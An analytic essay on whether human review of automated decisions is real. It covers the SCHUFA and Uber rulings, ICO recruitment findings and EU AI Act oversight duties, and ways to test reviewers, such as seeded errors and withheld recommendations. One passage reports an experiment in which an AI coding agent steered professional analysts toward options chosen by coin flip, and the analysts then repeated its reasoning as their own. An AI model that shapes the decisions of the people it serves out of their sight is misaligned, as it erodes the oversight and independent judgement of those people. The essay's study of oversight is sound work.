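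In December 2023, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), decided *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

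The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On the effect, the CJEU relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The CJEU concluded that a score with such a determining role is itself a decision, even though the bank is the one that refuses the loan.

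Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring because it would not have made a decision, and the bank generally couldn't because it doesn't have the information. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if the person affected never invokes it.

"In almost all cases" is effectively an approval rate, the share of low scores that lenders follow. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that this factual finding made the score a decision. A bank might have refused the same applicants after looking at their income and debts, but the CJEU didn't have to settle this because the German court's question already described the lender as drawing "strongly" on the score. The CJEU also didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before the score becomes the decision. A lender that regularly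 approves people with low scores after examining their finances would have a good argument that the score doesn't determine the outcome.

### Uber's human reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined human reviewers more directly in April 2023, in linked cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary reports that the drivers had no personal contact with Uber and lost significant income. They asked Uber for information about the decision, and their right to an explanation of its logic depended on whether the decision was automated.

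Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the algorithm's decisions. The lower court accepted this, but the appeal court found on the facts that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* notes that the appeal court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding the relevant information. In the Ola case, the drivers wanted information about matters such as their "fraud probability score" and how the company allocated rides. The appeal court treated several of these processes as automated decisions too.

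The law firm BDK Advokati reports that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers in the deactivation case, but that the fourth driver had not sufficiently shown the same. In October, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties to fired drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

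The CJEU relied on evidence of how often lenders refused people with low scores, while the Amsterdam court considered how substantive Uber's human reviews were. A company that nearly always follows its system's output could still win under the Amsterdam approach if it showed that competent people had examined each case, but its position would be weaker if it could prove only that someone had clicked to approve the output.

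### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and later added Article 22A, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings on recruitment, the regulator (the ICO) treats involvement as meaningful if a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Involvement isn't meaningful if the person simply applies the system's output without properly considering whether it was appropriate.

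Most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed they passed this test. Their software scored job applicants, and managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select people by hand. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants. It concluded that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

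In the ICO's case study, a tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications first, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked on each one. One recruitment round can therefore contain both human and automated decisions.

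An overall override rate would not show this. Suppose a tool recommends rejecting 800 of 1,000 applicants and interviewing the other 200. The manager reads those 200 applications carefully and turns down 80 of them, but rejects the 800 unread. Her override rate is 8%, higher than the Spanish police officers' rate, yet no human made a decision about 800 of the applicants. Splitting the rate by type of recommendation would show that she never overrode a rejection. It wouldn't prove that she hadn't read those applications, because all 800 applicants might have been unsuitable, so the ICO also needs evidence of how managers work.

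Designing the scoring doesn't count as human involvement either, because the designers do their work long before anyone applies and can't alter the outcome for a particular applicant. Employers can either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every applicant or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

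The recruitment findings set no minimum override rate or review time, but the ICO's general guidance on AI has advised organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject a system's output, and why. It warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed its output. Frequent agreement alone is therefore little more than a reason to ask for further evidence.

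### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The GDPR's test is whether a human made a particular decision, while the EU's AI Act regulates the system and the organisation around it. Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR is widely read as requiring a human approval step, which any mandatory signature provides, whereas the AI Act requires someone who is able and prepared to intervene effectively.

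Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that develop the systems) must design them so that the people assigned to oversee them can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
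- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

If a system identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

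The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases. The system generates these logs automatically, so an organisation could comply and still have no record of why a reviewer agreed.

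None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, or in those products' safety components.

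Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act requires providers to make awareness of automation bias possible, but deployers control many of the bias's causes, such as workload. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers should share the duty. They also warn that providers may treat it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. Such a notice might achieve little, since students in Skitka's experiments who learned about automation bias still missed as many events as other students when the aid did not flag them.

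Enforcement may also be difficult. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) observes that a regulator can see whether an organisation appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person could catch an error. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but his point is sound. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

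Bauer also describes draft European Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under these guidelines, adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't actually overturn the output. The drafters were evidently worried about the same kind of evasion as the data protection regulators.

### The case for and against numerical thresholds

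All these rules refer in some way to authority, competence or information, but none specifies how often a reviewer should disagree or how long a review should take. Lawmakers do set numbers elsewhere, since the AI Act requires two people to check biometric matches and six months of log retention.

The main argument for a numerical threshold is that words like "meaningful" are easy to satisfy on paper. The employers in the ICO's study sincerely thought their managers were deciding. With a threshold, inspectors could check a number without reopening every file, and organisations would have a warning before a case reached court. A minimum review time seems especially attractive after Cigna denied claims in batches.

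Override rates are a poor legal test of whether a human's approval counts as a decision. The right rate depends on how often the system is wrong, which varies between systems and changes with each update. Suppose the law required reviewers to override at least 5% of recommendations, and a system was wrong in only 1% of cases. In 1,000 cases, reviewers would have to override 50 recommendations, at least 40 of them correct. Those 40 overrides would leave the people affected worse off, even though the rule was meant to protect them. Reviewers could also meet the quota by changing the outcome of trivial cases.

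Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that if the law punishes only excessive reliance on AI, providers have a reason to design systems that encourage people to disagree with the AI. The deployer then bears the consequences of the resulting errors, and the rights of the people affected may suffer. They accept that lawmakers may have chosen this deliberately, preferring some human error to a shift of power to machines.

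It may also be unclear which decisions were errors. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues in which ten men and ten women apply for a job and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The provider considers a system fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails. But a reviewer might reasonably consider the selection fair, since selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context, so a court could agree with a reviewer who accepted the list even though it fails the provider's test.

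Proving automation bias in a single case is harder still, because one decision is rarely enough to show bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the only practical method for now. An expert could examine the information given to reviewers and check time stamps for signs that they weren't paying attention.

A minimum review time is easier to defend than a minimum override rate, because it can be based on how long the work takes. But a universal minimum would not suit both simple and complicated cases, and reviewers could meet it by leaving the file open on the screen. Review times and override rates would work better as triggers for an investigation. A regulator could require an organisation to explain an average review time shorter than the task seems to need, or a category of recommendation that nobody ever overrides. The organisation might have a good explanation. It could also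 still be found at fault with normal figures if other evidence showed that reviewers were not really assessing the recommendations.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green thinks that refining these tests misses the larger problem. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, and all 20 are laws or proposed laws. He finds that people can't reliably do what the policies require. Because lawmakers assume they can, he argues, the policies make it acceptable to use algorithms that are inaccurate, biased or unsuitable for the job. A government agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human in charge, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

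If he is right, a useless review is worse than none, because it reassures the public and makes a bad system easier to adopt. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

Green would let government agencies use algorithms with oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with human oversight. The agency must also provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It must then publish the justification, and the public must review and approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. This reverses the burden of proof, because most current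 rules let an agency assume that its reviewers are effective until someone shows otherwise.

One reply is that oversight fails because organisations set it up badly. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) agrees with much of Green's diagnosis, warning that adding a human doesn't in itself improve outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability. But it treats these failures as partly fixable, and recommends training, clear interfaces, regular audits and enough time for review. The clinicians who read knee scans and the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County support this reply. Both groups had good information of their own and departed from the system's output more often when it was wrong, so the general claim that people can't oversee these systems effectively is too strong.

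These successes are the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce, so they don't defeat his proposal. They show that oversight can work for a particular task, with particular people and information, and an agency using a different system would have to show that its own oversight works. A harder problem for Green is that the evidence may go out of date. Reviewers who perform well in a trial may stop checking after a year of correct recommendations, or the agency may double their caseload. A single approval before launch would not catch these changes, so the agency would have to keep testing. Public approval could also become a formality if few people read the reports.

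Another reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. Someone who has lost a job or a benefit may want a person to hear their explanation, which is one reason the GDPR includes a right to express a view and contest the decision. Green recognises the value of responding to individual circumstances and lists it among the motives for oversight policies. But a token review doesn't serve these purposes either. Uber's drivers had human reviewers but no personal contact with anyone before they lost their accounts.

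## Which tests can tell real review from a formality?

To produce the kind of evidence Green asks for, an agency would need cases with known correct answers, or decisions made without the AI's recommendation for comparison, and an ordinary log has neither. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between detecting a system's errors and the harder goal of "synergy", where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. A reviewer who rejects too many correct outputs could pass a test of error detection and still fail a test of synergy.

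### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a case that an organisation knows is wrong and places among real ones to see whether the reviewer catches it. Schwaninger and Wales point out that the idea is older than airport security. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote that people had often suggested something like it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection, or TIP. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software added the item. If it did, the officer checks the X-ray again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

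The fictional items vary a lot in difficulty, so an officer's score could be mostly luck. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They split each officer's results in two and checked whether the same officers did well in both halves. In the first six months, it took 93 images per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between officers. It took 357 to reach 0.9, the ideal if a score affects someone's job.

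An officer at this airport saw an average of 345 fictional items in six months. A caseworker who handles 20 cases a day, 3% of them seeded, would see three seeded cases a week and need more than seven months to reach 93.

Officers with better TIP scores also found more of the real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through the checkpoint. Overall, officers found 79% of these items, a smaller share than they found of the fictional ones, so a reviewer who catches 90% of seeded errors may catch less than 90% of real ones.

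The evidence that seeding keeps people attentive is weaker. Seeding should help in principle, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. The average score at this airport rose over the four years, but the officers may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, and there was no comparison group working without TIP. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which airport officers' performance on TIP images fell after ten minutes when the workload was high, so seeding evidently didn't prevent the decline.

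TIP can also mislead the officers. An officer who has spotted something suspicious may relax when the system reports that no fictional item is present, even though the bag could contain a real weapon.

The airport's data also contained no usable false alarm rate, so an officer who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score. An office can avoid this problem by planting correct recommendations that look odd as well as wrong ones. It can then measure both the catch rate and the false override rate, and use them to calculate the reviewer's sensitivity. The office also has to stop a planted decision from taking effect if the reviewer approves it, or a real claimant could lose a benefit because of a test.

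### How many seeded errors it takes

If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance of missing none of n seeded errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. By convention, a perfect result rules out any value of m that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The highest miss rate still possible is therefore

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
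|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |

With a single miss, it takes about 470 cases instead of 300 to show that the rate is below 1%.

Showing that review is failing takes far fewer seeded errors. By the same formula, a reviewer who approves all 30 seeded errors almost certainly catches fewer than 10% of them. Pooling results across reviewers also helps. If ten reviewers each catch all 30 of their seeded errors, the group's average miss rate is probably below 1%, although any one reviewer's rate could still be much higher. Anthropic's dangerous-command test relied most heavily on pooling. It gave each tester only one seeded command, so it measured the group well but each individual hardly at all.

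### Recording the person's judgement first

An organisation can measure deference by asking reviewers for a decision before and after they see the system's recommendation. Suppose Carol decides 1,000 cases alone and then sees the system's answers, which differ from hers in 120 cases. She switches to the system's answer in 80 of those cases and keeps her own in the other 40.

Someone then has to establish who was right, but only in those 120 cases. In a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of Carol and the system is right whenever they disagree. If 65 of her 80 changes corrected a mistake and 15 spoiled a right answer, seeing the recommendations removed a net 50 errors. If those numbers were reversed, it added a net 50. No one checks the 880 cases where she and the system agreed from the start, so this method can't detect mistakes they both made.

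The main drawback is that Carol has to do all the work herself before she gets any help, which may use up the time the system was supposed to save. An office could ask for a first judgement in only a random 5% of cases.

Having reviewers judge a sample of cases before they see the AI's output can improve the decisions it is meant to measure. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants in simulated cases, with support from a supposed AI either before or after they gave their own judgement. Wrong support affected them more when it came first. Reviewers may therefore look more independent in the sample than they are in their other work.

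Reviewers also sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to the system. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, question the assumption that scientists' ratings of research ideas stay fixed. Asking some reviewers to decide twice, without showing them anything in between, would show how often this happens.

### Withholding the recommendation at random

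The organisation can also hide the recommendation in randomly chosen cases and compare decisions made with and without it, as the court in Dane County did with its risk score. An experiment led by researchers at Harvard Business School shows how much more this comparison can reveal than an approval rate alone. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 72 experts and 156 other volunteers to screen 48 entries to a 2024 health competition. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons for it.

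*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the technology services firm Okoone, reports that the evaluators who saw the AI's recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time. Those who never saw it made the decision it recommended 54% of the time. So most of the 75% approval rate is agreement that would have happened anyway, and about 21 points came from showing the recommendation. If nobody moved away from the AI's view after seeing it, the recommendation reversed nearly half of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it.

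With about 80 cases in each group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. Detecting a rise from 75% to 80% would take about 1,100 per group, and more if a few reviewers handled all the cases, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

Withholding a recommendation can be hard to justify if it is known to be accurate, as with the knee scans. The test may also underestimate the system's influence if reviewers have learned what it usually recommends and apply that when the recommendation is hidden. The test can show that the recommendation changed decisions, but finding out whether it improved them requires outcomes or an independent judgement of each case.

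### Choosing the recommendation by coin flip

Some decisions have more than one defensible answer, so a reviewer can't be marked wrong for agreeing with the AI. *Who's Aligned to Whom*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tests review of these decisions too. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a programme from data and recommend whether to continue it. At each of four points in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

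Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% versus 14%). Analysts who had already taken a side often switched.

Both options were reasonable, so analysts who followed the agent weren't wrong, and they might have resisted a clear mistake. The effect on the final recommendation was also smaller and statistically uncertain. But the experiment shows who made the analytical choices without requiring a right answer for any of them.

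### Reopening cases later

In an audit of ordinary work, experts decide a random sample of old cases afresh, without seeing the AI's recommendation or what the reviewer did. The organisation then compares how often reviewers overrode recommendations that turned out wrong (the catch rate) with how often they overrode those that turned out right (the false override rate).

Reopening files to check a reviewer's decisions takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, 1,000 reopened files will contain about ten wrong ones. If the reviewer caught six of those, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Reopening only the cases she overrode would take less work, but it would never uncover an error that she approved. An audit also fails if the auditors rely on the same bad record as everyone else, as repeated reviews of the school in Minab did.

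Accidental faults allow the same comparison without anyone having to plant errors. When engineers find a bug like the one in Allegheny County, they can check whether reviewers followed the system less often when it was wrong. But an organisation can't schedule these faults, and some are too obvious to show much about how carefully people check. The organisation also needs to have kept the original inputs and the outputs reviewers saw, so keeping logs for six months won't help if the bug is discovered after a year.

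### Whether overrides follow facts the system lacked

A reviewer adds most when she knows something the system doesn't. To test whether reviewers use such knowledge, an office can list the information they see but the system never receives, such as what a claimant says in an interview. It can then compare cases where the system had the same inputs and made the same recommendation. If reviewers override equally often whether or not the interview revealed something important, the interview isn't affecting their decisions.

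*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who combines her own evidence with an AI's recommendation. If both rest largely on the same evidence, the recommendation adds little, and a worker who doesn't realise this will count the shared evidence twice. A more capable AI can then make her less accurate. New York judges may also have counted old warrants twice, which would have led them to override release recommendations rather than follow them.

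The comparison requires someone to record the extra facts consistently, preferably before reviewers see the recommendation. Otherwise reviewers may record only what supports their decision. The facts must also be relevant, unlike the missing telephone numbers that influenced the less accurate bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

Asking reviewers for their reasons is easier but unreliable. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent, so an inspector reading the justifications would have seen little sign of deference. More than half of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

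### Testing the usual remedies

Organisations often respond to doubts about oversight by having the system give reasons for its decisions. In the Harvard experiment, written reasons made evaluators 12 percentage points more likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejecting an entry on subjective grounds, such as quality. Experts were as susceptible to this as the other evaluators. The reasons made no significant difference when the grounds were factual.

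*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiment, reports that both groups with AI outperformed the group without it, but that giving reasons brought no further improvement. The newest version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reports that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons, because adding reasons led evaluators to reject more entries that a panel of experts would have kept. The panel had only four members, who could also misjudge an early-stage idea.

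Other research on explanations is less conclusive than some headlines suggest. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments in which people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when it explained its answer, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The researchers first called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 they revised the paper, dropped that title and reported that the differences in how many mistakes people caught with each type of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

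Another common remedy is to let people adjust the output. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people, mostly students, predicted how American teenagers ranked in a maths test. Participants chose between advice from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points.

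People who could adjust the algorithm's predictions did so in 63% of cases, often enough to look like active oversight. They adjusted the worst quarter of predictions less often than the rest (60% compared with 64%) and made smaller corrections to them. Their final predictions were slightly less accurate than those of people who couldn't change anything, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4. Participants had no feedback and only the nine facts about each student that the algorithm used, so experts with information of their own might have done better.

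They also made smaller adjustments to the algorithm's advice than to nearly identical advice from a person. The researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, says that participants were less likely to adjust the algorithm's advice. But according to the full paper, they adjusted both about equally often and only the size of the changes differed, so an override rate would not have shown the effect.

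Paying people to be right seems to help more, but not enough. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined to answer, and were right about a third as often as people without it. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made them follow the AI less and decline more often, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

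Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that such incentives become more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. A bonus for catching mistakes is worth little to someone who expects to see one mistake a year. Seeded errors could partly solve this by giving reviewers more chances to earn the bonus.

### How people can game the tests

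Once a figure affects someone's pay or job, people have a reason to improve the figure instead of the review. Override quotas and minimum review times are the easiest to game, because reviewers can meet a quota by changing trivial cases and a minimum time by leaving a file open on the screen. Ben's random overrides would also count toward a quota as much as Ann's accurate ones.

A test that asks reviewers for their judgement before showing them the system's recommendation is harder to game, but reviewers who know the system well can guess the recommendation and enter it. They will then rarely change their answers, and the test will count them as independent.

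People can also learn to recognise seeded errors. A fictional bomb, for example, may lie at an odd angle in a tray where the laptop, watch and belt line up. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 TIP images to 83 airport officers and found that items at odd angles were easier to detect. About one image in six had this flaw. They estimate that without it, officers would have missed 12.8% of the fictional items instead of 11.7%, so the effect at this airport was small.

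An office's seeded errors could be much easier to spot than real ones if, for example, the fake files have no old correspondence. Real past mistakes, with the identifying details changed, would make better test cases. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the images, especially the easy ones, when the average catch rate approaches 90%. Managers who are judged by their staff's scores have an incentive to keep the easy cases, so an outside body should choose the cases. Scoring false overrides as well as missed errors also makes cheating harder, because a reviewer who objects to everything will miss no errors but will score badly on false overrides.

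### When mistakes kill or outcomes stay hidden

An army can test its reviewers by planting false targets in a copy of the queue that isn't connected to any weapon. Planting them in the live queue could kill people if a reviewer missed one. The most useful planted errors would be plainly factual, such as a building listed as a naval facility that a newer source identifies as a school. Reviewers may behave differently in an exercise, and more carefully if they know someone is watching, so a bad result would be more informative than a good one.

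Withholding the recommendation is possible even in real operations. The army could give randomly chosen targets to a second analyst, who sees the raw intelligence but not the system's conclusion, and strike only if both reviewers approve. Suppose the second analysts reject 8% of proposals and the usual reviewers reject 1%. If the two groups are equally skilled and see the same intelligence reports, the recommendation is changing about seven decisions in every hundred. The army can measure this without knowing which targets were right. The test takes up analysts' time, but it adds protection rather than risk.

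When a decision makes it impossible to see how the alternative would have turned out, the choice of test depends on what is at stake. A lender can approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. A court can't randomly release or detain people to run a test, but it can compare judges who are assigned similar cases by rota. It can also plant factual errors in practice files, such as another person's conviction in a defendant's record, because these are errors regardless of what the defendant would have done after release.

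Small samples remain a problem when each error is so serious. A targeting unit that catches all 30 planted errors in an exercise could still miss 10% of errors in the long run. At that rate, if 100 of 1,000 proposed targets were wrong, the unit would approve ten of the wrong ones.
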